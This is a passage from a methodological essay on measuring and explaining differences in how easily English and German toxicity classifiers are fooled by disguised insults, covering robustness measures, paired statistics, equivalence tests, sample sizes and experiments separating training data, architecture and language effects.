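The last measure in the table comes from research on images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers on standard photos and on various harder sets. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent on a harder set, and another's falls from 90 to 76 per cent. The second is still slightly more accurate, but it has lost 14 points and the first only 5. Taori and colleagues want to call the first model more robust, and they treat accuracy on the standard photos as a confounder that has to be allowed for before comparing the two.

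To do this, they plot the accuracy of many ordinary models on the harder photos against their accuracy on the standard ones, and fit a line. The line gives the accuracy to expect on the harder set from a model with a given clean accuracy. Effective robustness is the distance of a model above or below that line:

Effective robustness = accuracy on the harder set − β(clean accuracy)

Here β is the fitted line. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so before fitting they convert each accuracy x to logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), which stretches both ends of the scale. Suppose the fit is logit(expected accuracy) = logit(clean accuracy) − 1, where the 1 is invented for illustration. The expected accuracy is then 0.60 for the first model and 0.77 for the second. The first model's accuracy of 0.75 gives an effective robustness of +0.15, and the second model's 0.76 gives −0.01.

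This becomes harder when the models have different training data, as English and German classifiers usually do. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on two collections of photos. Whichever collection they used to measure clean accuracy, the models trained on the other one looked more robust. A model does worse on clean photos that differ from its training data, so the line predicts a low accuracy for it on the harder set, and the model can easily exceed that prediction.

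The same could happen with an English classifier trained on Wikipedia comments and a German one trained on tweets. If the clean texts are tweets, the English classifier will probably do badly on them, and its accuracy under attack will look surprisingly good. Shi and colleagues solve the problem by measuring clean accuracy on both kinds of data and predicting from the two results together:

logit(expected accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on set 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on set 2) + b

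The fit gives the values of w₁, w₂ and b. In one of their tests, models trained on the ImageNet photo collection did 3.91 percentage points better than predicted from one clean set, but only 0.56 points better than predicted from both.

The drawback is that this method needs many classifiers. Shi and colleagues used 148 models, many of which they trained on random parts of the data. Toxicity researchers could do the same, but they would first have to check that a line fits results on attacked text at all, because both image studies concern natural changes in photos rather than deliberate disguises. Researchers with only one classifier per language cannot fit a line, but they can compare classifiers with similar clean accuracy and report accuracy before and after the attack.

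### The nine sentences rescored

The other four measures give these results for the nine sentences.

| Measure | English | German | Looks weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score drop | 0.28 | 0.38 | German |
| Mean score after the attack | 0.53 | 0.53 | Neither |
| Attack success rate, threshold 0.7 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 9 | English |
| Attack success rate, threshold 0.5 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 | German |
| Accuracy under attack, threshold 0.7 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | English |
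| Accuracy under attack, threshold 0.5 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | German |

The first two rows disagree because the German sentences started higher, which accounts for 0.093 of the 0.098 difference in mean score drop.

Which language looks easier to fool depends on the threshold, because scores after the attack are spread more widely in German (0.03 to 0.94) than in English (0.36 to 0.64). At a threshold of 0.7, every English sentence gets through, but two German sentences (S4 and S9) are still flagged. At 0.5, only two English sentences get through, compared with four German ones. The ranking reverses between 0.57, where the attack succeeds on four English and five German sentences, and 0.58, where it succeeds on six English and five German.

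Two attacked English sentences, S2 and S4, have a score of 0.50 in Wunderlin's table. If a site flagged only scores above 0.50, the success rate would be 4 of 9 in both languages. The table rounds to two decimals, so the true scores could be on either side of 0.50.

Even after the German threshold is raised by 0.09 to allow for the higher clean scores, which language has the higher attack success rate depends on the thresholds chosen. With thresholds of 0.70 in English and 0.79 in German, the attack succeeds on 8 of 8 English sentences and 7 of 8 German ones. With 0.50 and 0.59, it succeeds on 2 of 9 and 5 of 9. The adjustment shifts all the German scores relative to the threshold but doesn't reduce their spread.

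All of these measures are valid. A site that wants to know how much abuse will get through should use the attack success rate at the thresholds it applies. A researcher who wants to compare the classifiers themselves learns more from score drops on a calibrated scale, because a verdict shows only whether a score crossed the threshold. Either way, testers should choose the main measure before they see any attacked scores, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the result they expected.

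### Could the difference be chance?

Suppose the tester has chosen the mean score drop. The German mean is 0.098 higher, but another nine sentences would have given another figure. The usual way to estimate how much it might vary has five steps:

1. For each pair, subtract the English score drop from the German one. From S1 to S9 the results are 0.59, −0.07, 0.06, −0.34, 0.25, −0.04, 0.15, 0.23 and 0.05.
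2. Take the mean of these differences, which is 0.098.
3. Calculate their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean. It is 0.257.
4. Divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs to get the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean: 0.257 ÷ √9 = 0.086.
5. Multiply the standard error by 2.306, the value for nine pairs in the t-distribution, and add and subtract the result from the mean. This gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to +0.30.

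The interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. It includes zero, a German drop larger by 0.30, and an English drop larger by 0.10. The corresponding p-value is about 0.29, which means that if the true difference were zero, nine pairs like these would give a mean difference at least this far from zero about 29 per cent of the time.

Without S1, the mean difference is 0.04 and the interval runs from −0.12 to +0.20. A test that counts only the direction of each difference depends less on any single sentence. The German score fell further in six pairs and the English score in three. Nine tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about half the time.

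The scores after the attack are no more conclusive, although their means are almost identical. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in means runs from −0.23 to +0.22, so the match could be a coincidence.

Steps 1 to 4 treat each sentence and its translation as a pair, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends when two models answer the same questions. Pairing removes the variation that both versions share, such as variation from some insults being easier to disguise in either language. It helps only a little here, because the correlation between the English and German drops is 0.30. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would have given a standard error of 0.094 instead of 0.086.

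McNemar's test is the matching test for verdicts. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which compares how language models respond to the same questionnaire items in Chinese and English, uses a version of it. The test uses only the pairs in which the two languages have different outcomes. At the 0.7 threshold, the attack succeeded only in English on two pairs and only in German on none, leaving out S6, whose English version wasn't flagged even before the attack. At 0.5, it succeeded only in German on two pairs and only in English on none. The p-value is 0.5 at both thresholds. Even if all the differing pairs favored the same language, the test would need six of them for a p-value below 0.05. At a rate of two in nine, a test set would need about 27 pairs to contain six.

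The evidence for a difference in consistency is firmer. The standard deviation of the score drops is 0.27 in German and 0.08 in English, so the effect of the attack varied about three times as much in German. The Pitman–Morgan test, which compares spread in paired data, gives a p-value of about 0.005, or 0.03 without S1. But this test is sensitive to extreme values, and the idea of comparing spreads came from looking at the scores. Uneven translation could also have made the German results more variable. Confirming the pattern would require a new set of sentences.

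### Testing for the absence of a gap

A p-value of 0.29 would not have supported Wunderlin's conclusion that the two models performed equally well, since a small or noisy test can give a high p-value even when there is a real difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call treating a high p-value as evidence of no difference one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

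No test can show that a difference is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter, if the tester says in advance what "too small" means. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common procedure, called "two one-sided tests":

1. Before collecting data, fix a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose it is 0.05 in either direction.
2. Test whether the data rule out a German score drop that is larger by 0.05 or more.
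3. Test whether they rule out an English score drop that is larger by 0.05 or more.
4. If both tests have a p-value below 0.05, conclude that the difference lies within the margin.

A 90 per cent confidence interval gives the same decision, because the two scores count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. For the nine sentences, the interval runs from −0.06 to +0.26, which extends well beyond ±0.05. The first of the two tests has a p-value of 0.70 and the second 0.06, so neither is significant. These data could establish equivalence only with a margin wider than 0.26, which is nearly as large as the English score drop.

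An ordinary significance test and an equivalence test, run together, can give four results: a difference that could be large enough to matter, a real but negligible difference, no detectable difference with evidence that any difference is negligible, or data too imprecise to decide. The nine sentences give the fourth result, so they don't establish whether there is a gap between the languages.

The margin should depend on how people will use the result. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking, for example, what smallest result would change clinical practice. A news site could ask how much extra abuse would have to get through in German before it hired another German-speaking moderator. For scores calibrated against readers' judgements, a margin of 0.05 means five readers in a hundred. By convention, drug regulators require the ratio between two drugs to lie between 0.80 and 1.25 to show that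 they are equivalent. Toxicity research has no comparable convention, so testers have to justify the margin themselves.

### How many pairs are enough

The sample size needed depends on the spread of the paired differences. The figures below assume the standard deviation of 0.257 from the nine sentences and a power of 80 per cent, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of the assumed size.

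| Aim | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a true difference of 0.10 | about 55 |
| Detect a true difference of 0.05 | about 210 |
| Show that the difference is within 0.10 | about 60 |
| Show that the difference is within 0.05 | about 230 |
| Show that the difference is within 0.025 | about 910 |

Halving the difference or the margin roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. With nine pairs, a test has about an 18 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10, so Wunderlin's comparison would probably have missed a gap of that size.

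The equivalence figures come from a formula in Lakens's paper, adapted to pairs:

Number of pairs = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (standard deviation ÷ margin)²

The two constants set the error rate at 5 per cent and the power at 80 per cent. The formula assumes that the true difference is zero. If score drops were actually 0.02 larger in German than in English, showing that the difference is within 0.05 would take about 455 pairs rather than 230.

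The standard deviation is uncertain because it comes from only nine pairs. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.49, assuming that the differences follow a normal distribution. Showing equivalence within 0.05 would take about 105 pairs at the low end of that interval and 840 at the high end. A pilot study with a few dozen pairs would narrow this range before anyone paid for hundreds of translations. If the budget can't cover the required number of pairs, the tester can accept a wider margin or present the study as exploratory. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, cites a 2020 study by Card and colleagues that found test sets of the usual size in language research too small to detect many of the effects that papers report.

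### Sentences, attacks and models

A set of 230 pairs could settle how one English model and one German model compare on sentences of that kind, but not whether German classifiers in general are easier to fool. Adding more sentences would make the estimate for those two models more precise but provide no information about other models.

In 1973, Clark named a version of this problem the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) recounts his example. One experimenter thinks that people do a task better with nouns than with verbs, and another thinks the opposite. Each picks a random set of nouns and verbs. If they ignore that some words are easier than others, both can find statistical support, because each result may hold only for the words in that experiment. A tester who chooses one classifier per language makes the same mistake, because the result may hold only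 for those two classifiers.

Classifiers for the same language can differ greatly in how easily they are fooled. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) trained two English language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same Jigsaw comments and ran the same attack on both. The attack succeeded on 67.9 per cent of the test texts with BERT and 32.6 per cent with RoBERTa, although their accuracy on unaltered texts was almost equal, at 78 and 80 per cent. Whether a German classifier with a rate of 50 per cent seemed easier to fool than an English one would therefore depend on which of these models it was compared with. With ToxiGen, another English dataset, as the training data, the rates were much closer, at 69.1 per cent for BERT and 60.8 per cent for RoBERTa.

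A general claim therefore needs several models, and an analysis that keeps the sources of variation apart. For classifiers that handle both languages, the difference between the German and English score drops can be written as:

D = g + p + k + m + e

Here g is the average language gap. The next three terms are how much the gap for a particular sentence pair (p), attack (k) and model (m) differs from that average, and e is the remainder. Each source adds to the uncertainty of g in proportion to its variance (the square of its standard deviation) divided by the number of pairs, attacks or models in the test.

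Suppose that D varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.20 and between models with one of 0.10, and leave out the attacks and the remainder. The two designs below each produce 1,000 values of D:

| Design | Calculation | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs, 1 model | √(0.20² ÷ 1,000 + 0.10² ÷ 1) | 0.100 |
| 100 pairs, 10 models | √(0.20² ÷ 100 + 0.10² ÷ 10) | 0.037 |

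The second design is almost three times as precise as the first. The first is also misleading because it uses only one model, which makes it impossible to estimate the variation between models. An ordinary analysis would omit that variation and give a standard error of 0.006 instead of 0.100.

If each classifier handles only one language, no model provides both the German and the English result needed to calculate D. Testers have to compare the average of several German classifiers with the average of several English ones, and both groups add to the uncertainty. Very small groups give wide intervals. With three bilingual models, for example, a 95 per cent interval based on the variation between them extends 4.3 standard errors to each side of the mean, compared with 2.3 for ten models.

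In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) measured some of these sources of variation for four language models answering questions in many languages. Accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 100, and each range covers the four models.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Choice of language | 5.1 to 12.0 |
| Choice of test questions | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Asking the same question again | 0.4 to 0.8 |

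They warn that leaving out any source of uncertainty understates the total. Their results also show that differences of several points between languages are normal. Even a precisely measured gap between English and German is a single comparison and can't stand for lower-resource languages in general. For classifiers that researchers train themselves, the equivalent of asking again is retraining with a different random starting point. An online service with fixed scores has no such variation until its owner updates the model.

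Attacks need slightly different treatment from sentences and models. A tester can sample sentences from a forum, but there is no list of all possible attacks to sample from, and most studies use only a handful. It is usually better to report the gap for each attack and limit the conclusion to those attacks. However, running more tests makes a false gap more likely. If a tester runs six independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one shows a false gap is 26 per cent. Holm's method, which *evalci* applies to all the comparisons in a study, keeps this chance at or below 5 per cent. With six tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 6, the next below 0.05 ÷ 5 and so on. Once a p-value misses its threshold, that gap and all those with larger p-values are treated as not significant.

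Many attacks are partly random, so a tester can make 20 misspelt versions of each sentence. These don't count as 20 independent sentences, because they all contain the same insult. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks models several paraphrases of each question and estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases. A toxicity tester can likewise resample whole pairs, each with all its attacked versions. The extra versions still show how much of the variation comes from the random placement of typos.

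The same study includes a test in which the true difference is known to be zero. For a language comparison, testers could paraphrase the English sentences in English, have readers confirm that both versions are equally toxic, and attack both. The average gap should be close to zero. If the gaps for individual pairs vary about as much as they do for English-German pairs, most of that variation comes from wording rather than language.

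Researchers usually fit all these terms together in a mixed model, which estimates the average gap and each source of variation from the same data. The method is well established in language research, and *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) uses it to separate differences between systems from differences between test sentences. But the model has to include the right terms. A common shortcut lets some sentences be harder than others but assumes the same language gap for every sentence. The nine sentences break that assumption, since their differences range from −0.34 to +0.59. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of automatic grading, found that such simplified models can lead to overly optimistic conclusions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the same warning, with its own first attempt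 as the example.

The data also limit which terms a statistical model can include. *DEPART* (2026), a study of 7 models in 54 languages, had only one result for each combination of model, language and test, so it couldn't separate an effect specific to one combination from noise. A toxicity study with only one attacked version of each sentence has the same limit.

### What to report

- The number of pairs, how many the testers dropped, and why.
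- The version of each classifier, or the test date if the service has no version numbers.
- The thresholds in both languages and the false-positive rate at each.
- The main measure and the equivalence margin, with a statement that the testers fixed both in advance.
- Mean scores before and after the attack, and success rates as counts ("7 of 9"), so that readers can see the denominator.
- The mean paired difference with its 95 per cent interval, and the 90 per cent interval next to the margin.
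- Separate results for each attack and each classifier.
- All individual scores, to full precision.

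## Separating the effect of training from the effect of language

If a study with several hundred matched pairs, calibrated scores and equally strong attacks still finds that German classifiers are easier to fool, the gap is probably real, but its cause is unknown. Developers may have trained the German classifiers less well, or something about German may make disguised insults harder to recognise. The cause matters in practice because developers can change only the training, for example by collecting more German comments.

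### Five explanations

Wunderlin's theory that the German model was "simply less advanced" could mean any of four things. The model may have learned from fewer labelled comments than the English one, or from comments with more labelling mistakes. Its developers may have trained it only on clean text, but trained the English model on misspelt insults as well. It may have an older architecture, the design that determines how a model splits up and processes text. Or it may have had weaker pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns general language patterns from unlabelled text. A fifth possibility is that German itself is harder for classifiers, regardless of how advanced they are.

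| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Less or worse labelled data | The gap shrinks as the German training set grows or its labels improve | English stays as robust as before when researchers cut its training set down to the size and quality of the German one |
| No training on attacked text | The gap shrinks for the kinds of attack that both classifiers have trained on | German stays just as far behind after both classifiers train on the same attacks |
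| Older architecture | The gap disappears when both languages use the same architecture | The gap is as large as before with a shared architecture |
| Weaker pretraining | The gap shrinks when the German model pretrains on more German text | The gap stays the same after equal pretraining |
| German itself | A gap remains after equal training, in several architectures | Equal training gives equal robustness, as shown by an equivalence test |

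Several of these explanations can be true at once. The shortcomings also tend to occur together, since a language with few labelled comments usually has few examples of text altered to fool classifiers, and developers have less reason to build a new model for it. Testing more of the classifiers now in use therefore won't separate the causes. To do that, researchers have to train classifiers themselves and change one thing at a time.

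### Labelled data

The most direct experiment gives both languages the same training:

1. Build a training set in the same way as a matched test set, with every text in both languages, and keep the two sets separate.
2. Start from two models with the same architecture and, if possible, equal pretraining.
3. Train one on the English texts and the other on the German ones, with the same settings. Repeat this from several random starting points.
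4. Attack both models on the matched test set and compare the gap with the one between the original classifiers.

If the gap disappears, unequal training caused it, although this experiment alone doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. If the gap remains, the cause must be pretraining or German itself, not labelled data or architecture. Most ready-made multilingual models have learned from much more English than German, so to separate those two causes researchers would have to pretrain two models on equal amounts of text, which is expensive.

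At the pace of the XHATE-999 translators, translating a training set of 10,000 texts would take about 450 hours. With less work, researchers can instead cut the English training set to the size of the German one, match its share of toxic texts, and replace correct labels with wrong ones until both sets contain about as many mistakes. If the English classifier then becomes as easy to fool as the German one, the shortage of good German data is enough to explain the gap.

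A learning curve shows how much of the gap comes from the amount of data. To draw one, researchers train the same architecture on increasingly large datasets and measure the attack success rate at each size. The rates below are invented.

| Toxic training texts | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 40% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 30% | 40% |

Suppose the developers trained the original classifiers on 8,000 toxic texts in English and 1,000 in German, and that attacks fool the English classifier 30 per cent of the time and the German one 70 per cent, a gap of 40 percentage points. With 8,000 texts, the German rate would fall to 40 per cent, so the smaller training set accounts for 30 of the 40 points and something else accounts for the other 10. In this example, German needs twice as many texts as English to reach the same rate. If the curves of rate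 against number of training texts were the same for both languages, the amount of data would explain the whole gap.

HateMonitors (Saha, Mathew and colleagues, 2019), one of the two systems in Wunderlin's main experiment, comes close to a test of this kind on clean text. It used the same architecture for German, English and Hindi, but the training data differed greatly between languages. The table gives the figures for hate speech. The last row, calculated from the test sets, is the F1-score of a classifier that labels every post as hate speech.

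| | German | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful training posts | 111 | 1,141 | 556 |
| Share of all training posts | 2.9% | 19% | 12% |
| Hateful test posts | 41 of 850 | 124 of 1,153 | 190 of 1,318 |
| HateMonitors, F1 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Labelling everything hateful, F1 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

English had ten times as many hateful training posts as German, so the low German score is consistent with a shortage of labelled data. Weak pretraining is a less likely cause, because Hindi scored as well as English even though far less Hindi than German text exists for pretraining.

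But hateful posts also make up a larger share of the English and Hindi test sets, as the last row shows, which favours those languages. Part of the difference between the languages is therefore not due to training.

A classifier's score on a category depends on more than the number of training examples. German had just 86 training posts labelled as profane, fewer than its 111 hateful ones, but the F1-score for profanity was 0.19. English had 451 training posts labelled as offensive, but the F1-score for that category was 0.00. A classifier can probably learn common swear words from a few examples, whereas telling hateful posts from offensive ones depends on context. Saha and colleagues report that their models confused the two.

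Researchers could easily test the effect of this shortage by deleting English posts until 111 of the remaining 3,819 were hateful, as in German, and training the English model again. If its F1-score fell from 0.28 to about 0.04 on a test set with the German share of hate speech, the imbalance would be enough to explain the German result. They would then have to attack both models, because the HateMonitors scores don't measure robustness.

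### Attacked text

To test whether German classifiers are easier to fool because they lack training on attacked text, researchers need two classifiers in each language, one trained only on clean text and one also trained on attacked text. If the lack of training explains the gap between the languages, the gap should be smaller for the classifiers trained on attacked text. Testing on a kind of attack absent from the training shows whether the classifiers learned to resist attacks in general or only the kinds they trained on.

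In English, training on attacked text can repair almost all the damage from one kind of attack. Lees and colleagues tested Perspective's new byte-based model on English comments with disguised letters, then trained it on comments with about 30 per cent of the letters disguised. Its AUC returned to 0.860, about the same as on clean comments. A model with a fixed vocabulary recovered to 0.845, 0.021 below its result on clean comments. The training therefore helped both models, but the newer one slightly more. The training and test disguises came from the same list of substitutes, so unfamiliar disguises might still have fooled the models.

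The best German evidence comes from Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*. They started with gelectra-large, a language model pretrained on German, and trained it on existing datasets that included DeTox, HASOC and RP-Crowd. Over four rounds, annotators then collected texts meant to fool it, and the researchers retrained it after each round:

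1. The annotators invented texts freely.
2. They checked German translations of English texts that the model had got wrong.
3. They checked newspaper sentences that the model had flagged as hate speech, nearly all of which were harmless.
4. They rewrote difficult texts so that hateful ones became harmless and harmless ones hateful.

The resulting dataset, GAHD, has 10,996 texts, of which 42.4 per cent are hate speech. The model's F1-score, averaged over both classes, rose from 0.623 to 0.822 on GAHD texts held out from training. Its accuracy on the German part of HateCheck, a set of short artificial test sentences, rose from 0.768 to 0.890.

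These figures cover much more than spelling, because many GAHD texts fool a classifier through their content, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. HateCheck results are separated by kind of sentence, including disguised sentences. The table gives the share of these that the model classified correctly before and after training on GAHD.

| HateCheck sentences in German | Before | After |
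|---|---|---|
| Hateful, neighbouring letters swapped | 0.964 | 0.821 |
| Hateful, letters missing | 0.907 | 0.943 |
| Hateful, spaces removed | 0.884 | 0.923 |
| Hateful, spaces between letters | 0.477 | 0.703 |
| Hateful, leetspeak | 0.897 | 0.929 |
| Harmless, neutral about a protected group | 0.357 | 0.943 |
| Harmless, positive about a protected group | 0.243 | 0.772 |

Even before this extra training, the German model detected 88 per cent of the hateful sentences with spaces removed and 90 per cent of those in leetspeak. In Wunderlin's experiment, leetspeak had reduced the F1-scores of Perspective and HateMonitors to zero. The tests used different sentences, and the attacks may have differed in strength, but the result suggests that a German classifier can recognise hateful sentences altered in these ways.

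The model achieved some of this by flagging too much. Before the extra training, it wrongly flagged 64 per cent of the neutral sentences about protected groups and 76 per cent of the positive ones. A model that flags any mention of a minority will also catch many disguised insults, as long as the group's name is still recognisable. After training on GAHD, it flagged far fewer harmless sentences, which may be why it missed more of the insults with swapped letters.

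Another experiment supports this explanation. Goldzycher and colleagues trained the model with 800 extra texts from a single round. Adding texts from the second round, which are mostly hateful, raised accuracy on hateful sentences with spaces between letters from 0.477 to 0.877 but lowered accuracy on neutral sentences about protected groups from 0.357 to 0.043. Adding texts from the third round, almost all of them harmless, lowered accuracy on the hateful sentences to 0.277 and raised accuracy on the neutral ones to 0.807. Changing the mix of hateful and harmless training texts can therefore make a classifier look more or less robust.

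When researchers add attacked texts to the training data, they should attack the same share of toxic and harmless texts, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of abuse. They should also train a control classifier with the same number of additional clean texts and the same mix of labels. Otherwise they can't tell whether an improvement comes from the attacks or from having more data.

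English had a public dataset of this kind by 2021, three years before GAHD, which Goldzycher and colleagues describe as the first in German. In 2022, developers of English classifiers could therefore have trained on more adversarial text than developers of German ones. That fits the second explanation. But Goldzycher and colleagues trained no English model, so while their results show that adversarial data can improve a German classifier, they don't show that a lack of it causes a gap with English.

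### Architecture and pretraining

Two English classifiers from the same company can differ in robustness even when they do equally well on ordinary comments. *Lost in Distillation* (Chvasta, Lees and colleagues, 2022) studied distillation, which means training a small, fast model to copy the outputs of a large one. The large models used BERT, and the small ones used an older design that detects short sequences of words. The table gives their AUCs on the English HateCheck.

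| Model | Public training data | With Jigsaw's private data added |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.701 | 0.831 |
| Small, trained to copy the large one | 0.575 | 0.664 |

The small model with the private data did slightly better than its large counterpart on ordinary comments, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the difference on HateCheck. Sentences with swapped letters were among those where the small model did worst relative to the large one. The small model had also trained on more examples, 36.5 million compared with 6.8 million, so more data did not make up for its weaker architecture.

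The differences between the two columns are nearly as large as those between the two rows. They can't be attributed to labelled data alone, because the large model in the second column was also pretrained on more than 1.5 billion user comments. Still, both models worked in English. If a service used the large model for English and the small one for German, its classifier could look easier to fool in German for reasons unrelated to the language.

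The choice of model may matter more outside English. Lees and colleagues trained five models on the same 38 million labelled comments in 18 languages and tested them on clean text. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.969 to 0.982 in English and from 0.726 to 0.947 in Dutch, a close relative of German. The models differed in both architecture and pretraining, so this comparison can't separate their effects. German was in the training data but not in the test, because Jigsaw concentrated on languages for which Perspective had no good model yet.

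Pretraining also has its own effect. *Investigating cross-lingual training for offensive language detection* found that a better pretrained model brought large gains, and that training on other languages first helps when the target language has little labelled data. A shortage of German labels might therefore do less harm to a classifier that has also been trained on labelled English.

General language models can do well on German without any training on GAHD. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4 had an F1-score of 0.833 on the GAHD test texts, slightly above the retrained German model's 0.822. Perspective scored 0.610 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.695. Among the LeoLM models, which had additional German pretraining, the score rose with size, from 0.463 for the smallest to 0.762 for the largest. These tests date from 2024, and annotators chose many of the texts because they fooled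 gelectra-large, so the scores don't rank the systems fairly. But they are evidence that current methods can handle adversarial German.

To rule out differences in architecture, researchers can attack the same multilingual model in both languages. Any remaining gap can't come from different designs or from an update that reached only one language, but it can still come from unequal training data. For example, the 38 million comments in Jigsaw's training set were mostly English. A shared model's vocabulary may also suit English better.

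Training the classifiers in three ways gives more information:

- One language model per language, each pretrained and trained only on that language.
- One multilingual model, with a separate copy trained on the labelled data of each language.
- One multilingual model, trained on the labelled data of both languages together.

If the German classifier improves between the first and second versions, its original pretraining was probably too weak. If it improves between the second and third, it probably had too little labelled data and benefits from the English labels. If the gap between German and English stays the same in all three versions, none of these changes addresses its cause.

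### Which model served German in 2022

Architecture can explain a gap between English and German in Wunderlin's nine sentences only if Perspective used different architectures for the two languages when she tested it. Jigsaw introduced its new multilingual model on 9 December 2021, for ten additional languages. According to Lees and colleagues, English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish stayed on the older models, though an appendix to the same paper lists Russian among the languages on the new model. English users could try the new model under an experimental label, but the regular Toxicity score still came from the old one.

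In early 2022, then, English and German both had older models. This may no longer have been true when Wunderlin finished her thesis in December. She writes that German had not yet moved to a newer model, but she cites the February paper, in which Jigsaw announced that it would move the remaining languages over time. An experimental English version already existed, so English may have moved first.

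If both languages were still on older models, the nine-sentence test compared two separately trained systems whose details Jigsaw never published. If English had moved to the new architecture, the test compared that with an old one, and the German model did surprisingly well. We can't tell from the sentences which is right, so they aren't evidence for or against an effect of architecture.

### The change in English from 2018 to 2022

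The nine sentences allow one comparison within a single language. In English, the mean score drop was 0.61 in 2018 and 0.28 in 2022. This change of 0.33 is more than three times the difference of 0.10 between English and German in 2022. It is also much more certain. The English drop shrank for every sentence, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean change is 0.24 to 0.42, while the interval for the difference between the languages includes zero.

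Jigsaw's changes to one English model thus had a larger effect than switching from English to German. Differences in development can be large enough to create or hide a gap of 0.10 between two languages. The comparison doesn't show whether they did so in 2022, or whether the English improvement came from more data, attacked text or a new design.

The improvement is also smaller than it looks, because only 0.20 of the 0.33 comes from higher scores after the attack. The other 0.13 comes from a fall in the mean clean score, from 0.94 to 0.81. The model still improved considerably, since the drop shrank from 64 to 34 per cent of the clean score.

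Perspective's English scores generally fell during these years. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took about 100,000 English texts that other researchers had scored before September 2020 and rescored them in February 2023. The average score of the prompts, the opening parts of the texts, fell from 0.29 to 0.19. The number of full texts scoring at least 0.75 fell from about 25,000 to 5,228. The nine sentences had all scored at least 0.75 in 2018, so their lower clean scores are unsurprising and may have nothing to do with attacks.

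Scores can also change within months. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, when its results were only a few months old. Its measured worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent, and they found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. They recommend rescoring a fixed control set each time. In an attack test, this set should contain clean and attacked versions of the same texts, so that researchers can tell whether an update changed robustness or only the general level of the scores.

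The measured improvement also depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the attack succeeded on all nine English sentences in 2018 and on two of nine in 2022. At 0.7, it succeeded on every flagged sentence in both years, so a site using that threshold would have had no improvement.

Finally, the English sentences were not new to Jigsaw, because they came from its own website and two papers had already attacked them. The German translations were new in 2022. Wunderlin points out that Perspective stores the comments users send it unless they opt out. Jigsaw used stored comments to pretrain its new model, so the English model may have learned from these English sentences or from the attacked versions that researchers had submitted. That would have made the English model look more robust than it was and biased the comparison against German. Researchers with access to Perspective can check this until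 the end of 2026 by applying the same attack to new English insults of similar strength.

### German itself

Evidence that the language matters comes from speech recognition. In *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022) attacked English and German versions of DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text program. They added noise to recordings so that the program transcribed them as sentences the attacker had chosen. Four experiments, each with 40 attack scenarios, used different kinds of false sentences, such as longer ones or ones with the meaning negated.

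Nearly all the attacks succeeded in both languages, so the researchers compared how much effort the attacks took. They used four measures per attack, including the number of rounds of calculation before the first success and the loudness of the noise. This gives 16 comparisons for each attack.

| Attack | German significantly weaker | English significantly weaker | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
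| Added noise | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| Added noise, hidden from human ears | 1 | 3 | 12 |

Classifiers were clearly easier to fool in German with the simpler attack. The languages differed little with the more refined attack, and most of the few significant results showed classifiers being easier to fool in English. The 16 comparisons are weaker evidence than 16 independent findings, because an attack that succeeds early on one measure tends to do well on others.

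Markert and colleagues suggest that the difference between the languages may arise because German spelling is easier to predict from the sound of a word. They also argue that the German program's higher error rate doesn't fully explain the results. But the English program had much more training. It learned from 1,000 hours of speech, compared with about 162 for the German one. Each program also has a component that helps it choose likely words, built from 220 million sentences for English and 8 million for German. On ordinary recordings, the published word error rate was 8.26 per cent for English and 15.1 per cent for German.

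Mirdita (2020) describes the aim as comparing identical architectures trained on datasets in different languages, in *Language Dependencies in Generating Audio Adversarial Attacks*, the master's thesis from the same project. This rules out architecture as an explanation, but the amount of data, the language, or both could still explain a difference. Retraining the English program on 162 hours of speech would help to separate them. Even if a language effect remained, it might not apply to toxicity classifiers, which start from written text and don't have to match sounds to letters.

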